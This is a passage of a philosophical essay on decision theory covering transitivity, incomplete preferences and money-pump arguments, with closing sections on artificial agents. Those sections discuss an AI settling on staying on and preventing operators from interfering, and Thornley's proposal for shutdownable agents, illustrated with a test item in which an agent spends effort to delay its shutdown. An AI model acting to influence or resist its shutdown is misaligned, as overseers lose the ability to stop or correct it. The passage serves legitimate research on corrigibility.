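Neither approach deals with the pattern that contains a preferential gap, A ≽ B ≽ C ∥ A. Gustafsson excludes it by arguing for Completeness first, so his case for full Transitivity is no stronger than his case against gaps.

Without Completeness he can still establish strong acyclicity, the rule that if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then Xₙ is not strictly preferred to X₁. This forbids every circle that contains at least one strict preference, including both coffee examples, but it allows gaps. Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking, without reversing any of them, if and only if they are strongly acyclic.

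An intermediate rule requires only strict preference to be transitive. Besides strict circles and gaps, it must exclude the pattern A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A. This needs only the weaker premise that slightly improving C does not make it worse than A. Let C⁺ be the improved version, still less preferred than B. An exploiter offers an agent who holds A a series of trades, first for A⁻ (A minus a small payment), then for B, C⁺ and C. If she refused the first three, she might accept C, so she would rather accept C⁺ when it is offered. She would rather still accept B when that is offered, so she pays for A⁻ at the start.

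| Rule | Premise added to the argument for Acyclicity | Needs Completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity | None | No |
| Strong acyclicity | Souring or dominance | No |
| Transitivity of strict preference | An improvement doesn't make an option worse than one it was equal to | Yes |
| Transitivity | Souring or dominance | Yes |

### Regret

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden helped to develop, gives people a reason for circular choices. A chooser compares what she gets with what the rejected option would have given her in the same circumstances, and large differences count disproportionately. Suppose the wheel again has three equally likely colours. Ticket 1 pays £30 on red, £20 on blue and £10 on green. In the same order, ticket 2 pays £20, £10 and £30, and ticket 3 pays £10, £30 and £20. Ticket 1 beats ticket 2 by £10 on red and on blue but loses by £20 on green. If regret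 grows with the square of the difference, the two advantages count for 100 each and the disadvantage for 400, so she prefers ticket 2. By the same calculation, she prefers ticket 3 to ticket 2, and ticket 1 to ticket 3.

If she really feels regret, it belongs in the description of her outcomes. Getting £10 after passing up £30 is then a different outcome from getting £10 after passing up £20, and her preferences no longer run in a circle, as with Maurice. If she feels no regret and merely follows the formula, we can't defend her preferences this way.

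In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extend regret theory to choices among more than two options and show that a chooser with intransitive preferences who follows it can't be money-pumped "into bankruptcy". But the Upfront Money Pump works if she makes a single payment. Whether she would make it depends on whether she regrets only the option she is now turning down or also the offers she refused earlier.

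Regret theory has less support as a description of people than its examples suggest. In *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) tested whether people have the circular preferences predicted by regret theory and by majority rule, on which people prefer the option that is better in most events. They gave participants the same choices more than once and used changes in their answers to estimate how often they made mistakes. Very few participants repeated an intransitive pattern. So we can't defend circular preferences on the ground that ordinary sensible people have them, at least in choices of this kind.

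### Values that depend on the comparison

In *Rethinking the Good*, the philosopher Larry Temkin challenges the claim that "better than, all things considered" is a transitive relation. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, so we could in principle score each outcome separately and compare the scores. On his Essentially Comparative View, the factors relevant to an outcome's goodness can depend on which alternative it is compared with. In *Vaulting Intuition*, Voorhoeve (2013) identifies two core claims in Temkin's book: that the goodness of a distribution of benefits and harms is sometimes comparative in this sense, and that our intuitions about many cases give us reason to doubt transitivity.

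In one of Temkin's examples, a buyer is considering two fireplaces. The first costs $800 and would make the house moderately more comfortable, which seems worth it. The second costs $1,100, and its slight extra comfort seems worth the extra $300. But $1,100 seems too much to spend on any amount of fireside comfort, so having no fireplace seems better than buying the second. A salesman using the Upfront Money Pump could charge this buyer a dollar to leave him without a fireplace.

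Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, shows that the contrast between the two views doesn't settle whether "better than" is transitive. Suppose three outcomes score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three dimensions of value, and one outcome is better than another if it scores higher on most dimensions. The first is then better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, even though each outcome keeps the same scores in every comparison. Transitivity follows only if we can reduce each outcome's scores to a single number, for example by adding them. Muñoz doesn't recommend this majority rule, since it lets two trivial advantages outweigh one enormous disadvantage. He leaves open whether a more plausible rule would also yield circles.

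Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, denies that comparative value would undermine transitivity. Even if goodness depends on the whole set of options, the options within each set can still form a ranking. The fireplace buyer could then rank everything the salesman might offer, and if he sticks to that ranking, he can't be money-pumped. He is vulnerable only if his ranking depends on the pair in front of him at each moment. Defenders of intransitive preference need this version of comparative value, which is harder to justify when the buyer knows the whole series of offers in advance.

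### Noise and foraging

Circular choices can also come from a procedure that works well. Suppose X is better than Y by one point on each of three attributes, but each measured difference independently has a 10% chance of coming out as −10. A chooser who adds the differences picks the wrong option if at least one measurement is wrong, which happens 27.1% of the time. A chooser who counts the attributes on which X seems better errs only if two or more are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time. But counting attributes is majority rule, so this more reliable chooser will sometimes make circular choices when options have different strengths.

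Foraging can produce circular choices in a different way, because the available options carry information about the animal's situation. Imagine a bird that finds seeds and berries together only in winter, when it does best to take the seeds for energy. It finds berries and insects together only in a summer drought, when it does best to take the berries for water, and insects and seeds together only when it is feeding chicks, when it does best to take the insects for protein. An observer who recorded only the foods would see circular preferences. Muñoz discusses dice with a similar property, taken from Temkin. One die has the faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, another 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and a third 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3. The first beats the second more often than it loses, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so the die a gambler should back depends on which two are being rolled.

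The bird cares about survival and the gambler about winnings, and their preferences over these are transitive. The noisy chooser is a harder case because its choices really are circular, but the justification is still that counting usually finds the better option on a transitive scale. These examples justify tolerating circular choices but give no reason to value the options in a circle.

### Circles in artificial agents

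A designer can create circular preferences by accident when combining separate evaluators. Suppose one evaluator scores a program's draft answers for safety and another scores them for helpfulness. Given two drafts, the program picks the safer one if their safety scores differ by at least two points, and the more helpful one otherwise. Three drafts have safety scores of 1, 2 and 3 and helpfulness scores of 3, 2 and 1. The program prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the safety differences are small, but it prefers the third to the first. As in the coffee example, small differences are ignored but large ones are decisive. Three evaluators that vote on each pair can also produce circles, as in Muñoz's example.

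The designer can add the evaluators' scores with fixed weights, which removes the circles even if the evaluators disagree as much as before. Each draft then has one total, so no circle can arise. The designer could also sort drafts into safety bands, always prefer the safer band, and use helpfulness only to compare drafts within a band. This rule is transitive, but it may treat two drafts on either side of a boundary very differently even if they are nearly equally safe.

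To be sure afterwards that a system's strict preferences contain no circle, a tester has to examine practically every pair of options, since one unexpected answer can complete a circle. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs. Sorting them takes only about 10,000 comparisons, but a sorting program relies on transitivity and will return a ranked list even if the preferences are circular. Testing a random sample of triples takes fewer comparisons. If 300 randomly chosen triples contain no circle, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all triples do, but a single circle is enough for someone to exploit the system.

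Circular preferences can harm an agent even if nobody exploits them. A program that keeps replacing its current plan with one it prefers may never settle on a plan, and each replacement uses computing time. But an agent that moves in circles doesn't necessarily have circular preferences. One contribution to the LessWrong discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* considers an agent that is content to move from A to B to C and back forever, even if it has to pay. The agent may like that kind of history. If so, it is ranking whole histories, and that ranking can be transitive. To tell the two cases apart, a tester would have to offer the agent a choice between histories, including one in which it stays where it is and keeps its money.

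## Completeness: the case against leaving options unranked

The argument for full Transitivity assumes Completeness, but people seem to violate Completeness whenever they face a hard choice. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) retells the philosopher Ruth Chang's best-known example, in which someone is choosing between becoming a philosopher and a lawyer. She likes each career better in some respects and has no settled rate for trading those respects off, so she neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them.

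### The small-improvement test

Let P be the career in philosophy, L the career in law, and L⁺ the career in law with a slightly higher salary. She prefers L⁺ to L. If she were indifferent between P and L, Transitivity would require her to prefer L⁺ to P as well. But an extra few hundred pounds a year isn't enough to give her a preference between L⁺ and P. So she is not indifferent between P and L, and since she doesn't prefer either of them, she must have a preferential gap.

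Because the test relies on Transitivity, someone who doubts that axiom can describe the answers as an unusual kind of indifference, like that of the traveller who is indifferent between Austin and Boston whether Boston is free or costs a dollar. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (*Small amendment arguments*, 2025) work out exactly which rationality conditions this test and two similar ones need to reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and that they arguably reveal one only if the underlying relation is complete.

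Another way to resist the test is to say that her preferences are complete but indeterminate. There may be no fact about which ranking of the careers she has, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, a person who can't say which career she prefers has not necessarily violated Completeness. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) discusses a similar choice between playing the clarinet and practising law. It argues that the money-pump argument for Transitivity works if rational preferences may be indeterminate but must be complete, and fails if they may be incomplete.

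### Why having to choose is not enough

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports a common defence of Completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices". Demski accepted the axiom for much the same reason. The woman will end up in some career, but she may pick law the way people pick one of several identical tins from a shelf, in which case her choice doesn't reveal a preference.

If we treat every choice as a preference, an agent who leaves some options unranked can appear to violate transitivity. Suppose she tosses a coin to choose between unranked options. She might pick L over P on one occasion and P over L⁺ on another, and she will always pick L⁺ over L. Read as preferences, these choices form a cycle.

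Savage instead built his theory on the relation "is not preferred to". Nobody strictly prefers each of two options to the other, so at least one of them is not preferred to the other, and the relation is automatically complete. But it isn't transitive for someone with gaps in her preferences. L⁺ is not preferred to P, and P is not preferred to L, yet L⁺ is preferred to L. The definition guarantees Completeness, but we still need an argument that she should satisfy Transitivity.

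Another possible objection to Completeness is that it demands too much, since nobody has time to compare every pair of options. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. An agent therefore needn't store every comparison, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum it might have to do. This is a good answer to the objection about time and memory, but it doesn't cover the woman who has compared the two careers for months and still has no ranking.

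### The grounds for allowing gaps

The economist Robert Aumann called Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms in 1962. He thought that, like some other axioms, it was inaccurate as a description of real life, but that, unlike them, it was also hard to accept as a standard for how people should be. In one of his examples, someone chooses between a cup of cocoa and a lottery that gives either coffee or tea. She prefers the cocoa if coffee is very likely and the lottery if coffee is very unlikely. Completeness and Continuity together imply that she is indifferent at some exact probability, as the walker in the umbrella example was at 70%. It seems at least as reasonable for her to leave the two options unranked over a range of probabilities.

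Other defenders of gaps appeal to the values at stake. Joseph Raz treated insensitivity to small improvements as a mark of incommensurable value. Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. *Hard Choices Made Harder* contrasts parity with ambivalence, a state of mind that may correspond to a belief about the options' values but is not itself such a belief. Given this distinction, Raz's and Chang's views support permitting gaps but don't require anyone to have them. If two careers are on a par, a person makes no mistake by having a gap between them, but she may also make no mistake by coming to prefer one.

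### Two utility functions in place of one

An agent that leaves some options unranked can still have quite orderly preferences. Suppose the woman is torn between two ways of scoring the careers, and teaching is available as a third option.

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy (P) | 10 | 3 |
| Law (L) | 4 | 9 |
| Law with a small raise (L⁺) | 5 | 10 |
| Teaching (T) | 6 | 5 |

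She finds one option at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both functions. L⁺ scores higher than L on both, so she prefers L⁺. The two functions rank P and L in opposite orders, and the same is true of P and L⁺, so she still can't rank law against P after the raise. She could if the raise were large enough to bring law's score on the first function to 11. She compares lotteries by their average score on each function.

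Aumann represented incomplete preferences with a single function that gives a higher number to whatever the agent prefers. But this function also gives different numbers to options she leaves unranked, so we can't recover her preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) instead used a set of functions, from which we can also recover which options she leaves unranked. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, notes that every representation of this kind implies Independence. This is because mixing two lotteries with the same third one scales the difference between their expected values by the same factor on every function. So an agent can give up Completeness while keeping Transitivity, Independence and a form of Continuity.

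### From a possible loss to a forced one

Gustafsson calls the earlier non-forcing pump the Single-Souring Money Pump. In it, someone swaps an apple (A) for an orange (B) and may then swap the orange for the apple minus a penny (A⁻). In a variant that Peter Hammond published in 1988, she first chooses between two branches, one offering A⁻ or B and the other offering A or B⁻ (the orange minus a penny). On either branch, she may take a fruit minus a penny when the other branch offered the same fruit without the loss. As in the earlier pump, though, nothing forces her to take the worse option.

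Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution to force the loss. Under this principle, it is irrational for an agent to pass up an option for a later choice that might leave her with something worse and can't leave her with anything better. An outcome "might" result if she could reach it without choosing irrationally later.

Let A⁻⁻ be the apple minus two pennies, and suppose that a penny or two never settles which fruit she prefers. She starts with the apple, and accepting any offer ends the series. In the Precaution Money Pump she knows all four offers in advance:

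| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | A⁻⁻ or B | Must accept |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | B | May do either |
| 3 | B | A or B⁻ | Must accept |
| 4 | B⁻ | A | May do either |

We work backwards from the last offer, where she might take either the apple or B⁻ because she has a gap between them. At the third offer, refusing the orange could therefore lead to B⁻, which is worse than the orange, or to the apple, which she doesn't prefer to the orange. Precaution requires her to take the orange. Refusing the second offer then leads to the orange, and since she has a gap between the orange and A⁻⁻, she might accept or refuse. So refusing the first offer could lead to A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, or to the orange, which she doesn't prefer to A⁻. Precaution requires her to pay the penny, even though she would keep the apple for free by refusing all four offers.

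As in the money pump against cyclic preferences, the agent only has to trust herself to choose rationally at points she can reach without choosing irrationally. If small sums never lead her to rank the options, an exploiter can also add rounds before these offers and ask for a large payment at the start.

The argument has ten premises. Five are familiar from the pump against circles: the Principle of Unexploitability, backward induction, decision-tree separability, the possibility of the series of offers, and the principle that there is no rational luck. The other five are:

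- A gap survives some small worsening of at least one of the options. Gustafsson treats this as part of what "gap" means.
- If a gap survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives some small worsening of the other.
- If someone could have had X, it is irrational for her to go on to a choice between a soured X and Y and then take the soured X.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices in it is irrational.
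- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

The second item in this list has an exception. Someone may have a preferential gap between existing and never existing, and it is hard to see how never existing could be made slightly worse. Gustafsson sets such cases aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that an agent could face in some decision.

### Must an agent avoid a choice it could make well?

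At the third offer, the woman could refuse the orange and then keep her apple without going against any of her preferences. Under the principle of precaution, she should take the orange anyway, because if she refuses it, she might then pay a penny for an orange she could have had for free.

Gustafsson derives the principle from the last three premises in the list together with separability. Suppose the agent in the Single-Souring pump swaps the apple for the orange and then takes A⁻. That sequence is irrational, so one of the two choices must be. It can't be the later one, because by then she can no longer get the unsoured apple and she has a gap between A⁻ and the orange, so it must be the earlier one. The rationality of that earlier choice doesn't depend on what she does next, so it was irrational even if she then keeps the orange.

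In his 2016 paper, Gustafsson held that the first swap is irrational if she later takes A⁻ and rational if she keeps the orange. He now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on future events. He also rejects the idea that she should assume her earlier choice was rational and so keep the orange, lest she make that choice irrational after the fact. He argues that she can't undo having passed up the apple, so it shouldn't affect what she chooses next.

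The obvious objection is that she may know what she will choose. If she always keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative, she can swap the apple for the orange, certain that she won't pay to swap back. Gustafsson answers that his derivation makes no assumptions about her beliefs, so it should be just as convincing when she is certain. He suspects that the objection appeals to people because they think it would be irrational for her to break her own rule, a view that would contradict separability.

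This answer seems to miss the point, because she can be certain that she will keep the orange just by knowing her own habits, even if she doesn't think it would be irrational to depart from them. *Money-Pump Arguments* elsewhere uses predictions of this kind in backward induction, and it is unclear why an agent should ignore them when the later choice involves a gap in her preferences.

If predictions do count, one of Gustafsson's premises must be false. Rabinowicz offered a counterexample to the premise that an irrational sequence contains an irrational choice. In it, an agent is undecided between two rankings, one with B above A above A⁻ and the other with A above A⁻ above B. Trading A for B is fine on the first ranking, and trading B for A⁻ is fine on the second, but making both trades leaves the agent with A⁻ instead of A, which is worse on both rankings. Gustafsson objected that only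 a myopic agent would choose this way, so Rabinowicz added that the agent wrongly expects to stop at B. Gustafsson's remaining reply is that if no individual choice is irrational, nothing guides the agent away from the sequence at any moment.

But it is unclear why the sequence should count as irrational in the amended case. The agent made a reasonable prediction about herself that turned out to be false. People who lose money through a reasonable but false prediction about the weather are unlucky, and it is natural to say the same of her. On this view, we should reject the third premise in the list, because it implies that anyone who knew the offers and ended up with a soured option acted irrationally, even if she had good reason to expect that she would choose differently.

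The principle also gives strange advice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the apple scores 10 and 3 on the agent's two utility functions, the orange 4 and 9, and the orange minus a penny 3 and 8. If she refuses the orange at the third offer, she has some probability p of keeping the apple and otherwise ends up with B⁻. On the first function, refusing is worth 3 + 7p on average, which is more than the orange's 4 whenever p is above one seventh. On the second, refusing is always worth less than the orange. So if she thinks there is even a 20% chance that she will keep the apple, she has a gap between accepting the orange and refusing it. The principle still tells her to accept, as if a small risk were breaking a tie, although the two options are not tied.

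The case against incomplete preferences is therefore weaker than the case against cyclic ones. To keep what he has in the Upfront Money Pump, the job candidate must turn down contract C at the last offer even though he prefers it, whereas the woman with the apple can refuse every offer without turning down anything she prefers to the apple. A harmless habit, such as never choosing something worse than an option she has already refused, is enough to protect her without a resolute plan. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley similarly argues, using a puzzle about choosing between a scuba diving holiday and a safari, that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. As the forum post *there are no coherence theorems* points out, money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions that theorems do not, and in this case the assumptions are much less secure than the reasoning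 built on them.

### Opaque sweetening

Gaps also cause trouble in a single choice under uncertainty, with no exploiter involved. The best-known puzzle comes from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). Suppose an agent has a gap between an apple and an orange. A fair coin decides which fruit goes into the left bag and which into the right, and she doesn't see the result. Someone then adds a penny to the left bag. The puzzle is whether she should now prefer the left bag.

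Suppose an agent has no preference between an apple and an orange, even if a penny is added to one of them. A coin toss decides which fruit goes in the left bag and which goes in the right, and a penny is added to the left bag. Both bags give her a 50% chance of each fruit, and only the left one includes a penny, so it seems that she should prefer it. But however the coin landed, she is choosing between one fruit with a penny and the other without, and she doesn't prefer either. So it seems that she needn't prefer the left bag after all.

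In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson call the two principles Stochastic Dominance and Statewise Maximality. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of outcomes she prefers. Statewise Maximality permits her not to disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to result in an outcome she disprefers. The puzzle can't arise if her preferences are complete and transitive. If she didn't prefer the apple with a penny to the orange, she would find the orange at least as good, and therefore better than the apple alone. The orange with a penny would then be better still, so she would prefer it to the apple when the coin put the orange on the left.

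Francis and Gustafsson side with Stochastic Dominance, as does *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). They reject, among others, the argument that she should have no preference now because she would have none if she were fully informed. If she were fully informed, the reason for her lack of preference would depend on which fruit was on the left. With the apple there, she would be comparing an apple and a penny with an orange, and with the orange there, an orange and a penny with an apple. While she doesn't know which comparison she faces, the fruits balance out exactly and the penny is the only difference. The two-function rule gives the same answer, since the penny raises the left bag's average on both functions. Opaque sweetening is therefore a reason to reject Statewise Maximality, and an agent with gaps can do that without giving up much.

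### Negative Dominance

Lederman found a conflict that is harder to escape. Suppose someone likes having more apples and more oranges, but has a gap between her present holdings and the result of trading two oranges for four apples, and another between her present holdings and the result of trading two apples for four oranges. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which trade to make, she gains one apple and one orange on average, which she would certainly prefer to gaining nothing. Yet she doesn't prefer either possible result to what she already has.

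Under Lederman's Negative Dominance axiom, an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The rationale is that she will receive only one of a lottery's outcomes, never the lottery itself. The axiom is weak enough to let her prefer the left bag in Hare's puzzle, because an apple with a penny is better than an apple. For complete preferences, it is equivalent to a principle that everyone accepts, that if every outcome of one lottery is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first lottery is at least as good as the second. But Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence.

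The table of careers already shows the conflict. A coin toss between philosophy and law scores 7 on the first function and 6 on the second, while teaching scores 6 and 5. The woman therefore prefers the coin toss to teaching, although she has a gap between teaching and each career the toss could give her.

Lederman keeps gaps and Negative Dominance but gives up Independence, and he shows that such a theory is consistent. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) instead use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps. Their other main premise is a weak form of the ex ante Pareto principle, on which one lottery is better than another if it gives some people an unambiguously better prospect and everyone else an equally good one.

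The Pareto principle and Negative Dominance can conflict. Suppose that neither philosophy nor law is the better career for Anna or for Ben, and that adding a small bonus to either career doesn't change this. Under one scheme, a coin toss sends both of them into philosophy or both into law. Under another, the toss decides which of them enters philosophy and which enters law, and both get the bonus. Each person has an even chance of either career under both schemes, so the scheme with the bonus gives both a better prospect, and the Pareto principle favours it. But neither of its possible results seems better overall than both becoming philosophers, because one person has the same career plus a bonus while the other has a career that is neither better nor worse. The same reasoning applies to both becoming lawyers. By Negative Dominance, the scheme with the bonus is therefore not better.

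*Share the Sugar* presents this kind of reasoning as a general argument against incomparable values. The later version, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, targets "many forms" of moral and prudential incompleteness. The argument applies most directly to agents that choose on behalf of other people, since its Pareto principle is about what is good for each of those people.

Someone who wants to leave options unranked can avoid both conflicts by rejecting Negative Dominance, and there is an independent reason to reject it. Suppose Lederman's consumer can toss the coin a hundred times, making one of the two trades after each toss. About 99.9% of the time, she would end up with more apples and more oranges. Independence and the average outcomes imply that she should want each toss. Under Negative Dominance, she cannot prefer any single toss to keeping what she has, so she may refuse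 every toss and miss an almost certain gain. A lottery can improve her prospects for both fruits even when each outcome sacrifices one for the other, but she cannot prefer the lottery for that reason under Negative Dominance.

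## Artificial agents that leave some options unranked

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that artificial agents should never choose an option strictly worse than one they have already turned down, which is the same habit that protects the woman with the apple.

Suppose a program has her preferences and is offered A⁻, A⁻⁻, B and B⁻ in turn for its apple (A), as in the Precaution Money Pump. If it refuses the orange (B) at the third offer, the policy rules out taking the orange minus a penny (B⁻) at the fourth, so it keeps the apple. Refusing the orange therefore carries no risk of a loss, and the principle of precaution no longer requires the program to take it. If the program also sticks with what it has whenever it has no preference, it refuses the orange. It can foresee this at the first two offers. Since it prefers A to A⁻ and A⁻⁻, it refuses both and ends up with the apple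 for free.

Without the assumption about sticking, the program could still lose money. Suppose it expects to take the orange at the third offer. At the first offer, it then compares A⁻ with B, and since it has a gap between them, it may pay the penny. The policy doesn't prevent this because the program hasn't turned anything down yet. So the policy allows the program to avoid losing money but doesn't guarantee that it will.

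### Why the policy never conflicts with a preference

Thornley has a short proof that the policy doesn't make the program choose against its own preferences. Suppose the program turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the policy then makes it take Z although it prefers Y. The policy must have ruled out Y, so X ≻ Y. Since Y ≻ Z, Transitivity gives X ≻ Z. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, and a program that saw this coming would have taken X. The same holds for longer series with finitely many outcomes. There is at least one outcome to which the program prefers no other, and if the program heads for that outcome, the policy can never rule it out.

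The proof assumes that the program knows all the offers in advance, that it can predict its own later choices, and that its strict preferences are transitive. Money-pump arguments also make the first two assumptions, but the third is harder to justify. If A ≻ B ≻ C but the program has a gap between A and C, it might give up A, find that the policy forbids B, and have to take C. Gustafsson's argument against this pattern of preferences presupposes Completeness, so a defender of gaps can't rely on it.

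Gustafsson also objects that the policy violates decision-tree separability, since an apple the agent has passed up is a sunk cost. Thornley answers that designers only need to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that it plainly can. He seems right. If a program follows the policy reliably and never has to act against a preference, its designers lose nothing if philosophers consider it irrational, and the program has no evident reason to abandon the policy. Memory is a bigger concern for designers, because a system that starts each session with no record of the last one can't apply the policy across sessions, and an exploiter could spread the offers over several of them.

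### Petersen's result

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) has the agent compare whole plans, which supplies what the policy lacks at the first offer. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent rejects any plan that is worse than another plan still open to it, or that was worse than an available alternative at an earlier point. When the program with the apple considers the four offers, only the plans that end with A or B remain, so it never pays.

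Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force or even permit it to take a sure loss. He proves that his rule makes agents that leave some options unranked invulnerable, whether they replan at every step or use backward induction. A resolute agent is invulnerable by construction. He doesn't need strict preference to be transitive, because strong acyclicity is enough, and money-pump arguments can support strong acyclicity without assuming Completeness.

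The result extends to choice under uncertainty. For agents that replan at every step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof for agents that use backward induction does not need this restriction.

But under uncertainty, the guarantee applies to plans, not their results. Suppose the apple (A) scores 10 and 3 on the program's two utility functions, the apple minus a penny (A⁻) scores 9 and 2, and the orange scores 4 and 9. The program can swap A for the orange, and then has a 50% chance of being offered A⁻ for the orange. If it plans to accept that offer, its plan averages 6.5 and 5.5. Keeping A is better on the first function but worse on the second, and swapping for the orange and keeping it is worse on the first but better on the second, so Petersen's rule permits the plan. Half the time, the program then ends up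 with A⁻ after giving up A, which Thornley's policy would forbid. If the chance of the second offer is above six sevenths, keeping A is better on both functions, and Petersen's rule forbids the plan too.

### Would the agent fill its own gaps?

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that an exploiter could fill in the agent's missing preferences. Wherever the agent had no preference between two goods, he argued, the exploiter could swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. But an agent can lack a preference between two goods without agreeing to every swap, and one that follows Thornley's policy has a reason to refuse the swap that would complete the pump.

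John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, make a better case. They argue that an agent with gaps could do better by its own standards if it filled them. They picture the agent as two subagents, each with a utility function and a veto over trades. In their example, the subagents share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
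| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with the other two. Suppose they receive one pizza and one offer to swap it every evening. One evening in five, they get mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, which John vetoes. On the other evenings, they get anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni, which David vetoes. If both gave up their vetoes, David would be worse off, because the second offer comes four times as often as the first. So they sign a contract under which John gives up his veto and a single random draw determines whether David gives up his too, with a one-in-four chance that he does.

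| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Random contract | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so both gain. After the draw, the pair has a complete ranking, with either pepperoni or anchovy at the top and mushroom at the bottom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps are unstable, because an agent with them gains by committing to a ranking.

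Thornley replies that the fault is in the veto rule, which considers one trade at a time. Suppose the pair has mushroom and can swap it for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. The veto rule leaves them with mushroom, but an agent that looks ahead makes both trades without a contract. The same reply works for the nightly offers. An agent that plans before it knows which pizza it will get can adopt the contract's mixture of acceptances and refusals, because the mixture is better on both functions. It can still leave options unranked wherever ranking them would gain it nothing.

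An agent that doesn't look ahead, however, won't notice what it is missing, so it has no incentive to sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their subagents ignore the future while trading but consider it when they sign. They suggest that a designer or a training process might complete the preferences instead. A designer who wants incomplete preferences can leave them that way, but training might still complete them, a possibility Thornley leaves open.

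The gain also depends on which offers are likely. Suppose an agent picks A over B with probability p. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an improved A, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an improved B. The agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so committing to one option doesn't help.

Another worry is that rules like Petersen's gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, because every refusal restricts later choices. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily. If options appear that the agent had never conceived of, the rule can sometimes force a choice between options the agent can't rank. But Petersen proves that if we sort the options into groups so that the agent can rank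 any two within a group but none across groups, its choice remains arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups.

Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start. The agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on acts as if it had a complete ranking. If it left being shut down and staying on unranked, it might settle on staying on and then prevent its operators from interfering.

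### Gaps between histories of different lengths

AI researchers became interested in preference gaps because of shutdown. An agent pursuing almost any goal will usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it may resist being switched off. If its preferences are complete, it will be neutral between running and being shut down only when the two are exactly tied, and any small improvement to one will break the tie. If it instead has a gap between them, it will still have no preference after such an improvement.

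In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory is a possible history of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent can prefer one ten-hour history to another, but it has no preference between a ten-hour history and a twenty-hour one, however good either one is. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

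Thornley argues that outside a laboratory no action guarantees a particular length, so such an agent always chooses between lotteries that give every length some chance. From POST and some further conditions he derives Neutrality, the condition that the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability from one length to another. This is his reply to the concern that the agent might resist shutdown at random. Wentworth's objection is then much weaker, because the agent never has to settle on being shut down early or late.

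A test question in a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from June 2026, illustrates the condition. A model is drafting a speech that will receive a score out of ten. It can leave the time of its shutdown alone or spend some effort on influencing it:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Chance of late shutdown | Score if late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6.0 |
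| Influence it | 30% | 3 | 70% | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score influences the shutdown, but a neutral agent does not, because it compares a score of 4 with 3 and a score of 9 with 8.

Gaps alone don't produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, one that adds 20 points for a late shutdown and one that subtracts 20. It has no preference between any early result in the table and any late one. On the first function, influencing the shutdown averages 20.5 and leaving it alone averages 14. On the second, the averages are −7.5 and −2. Because the functions rank the two actions differently, the agent has a gap between them and will sometimes pay to keep running.

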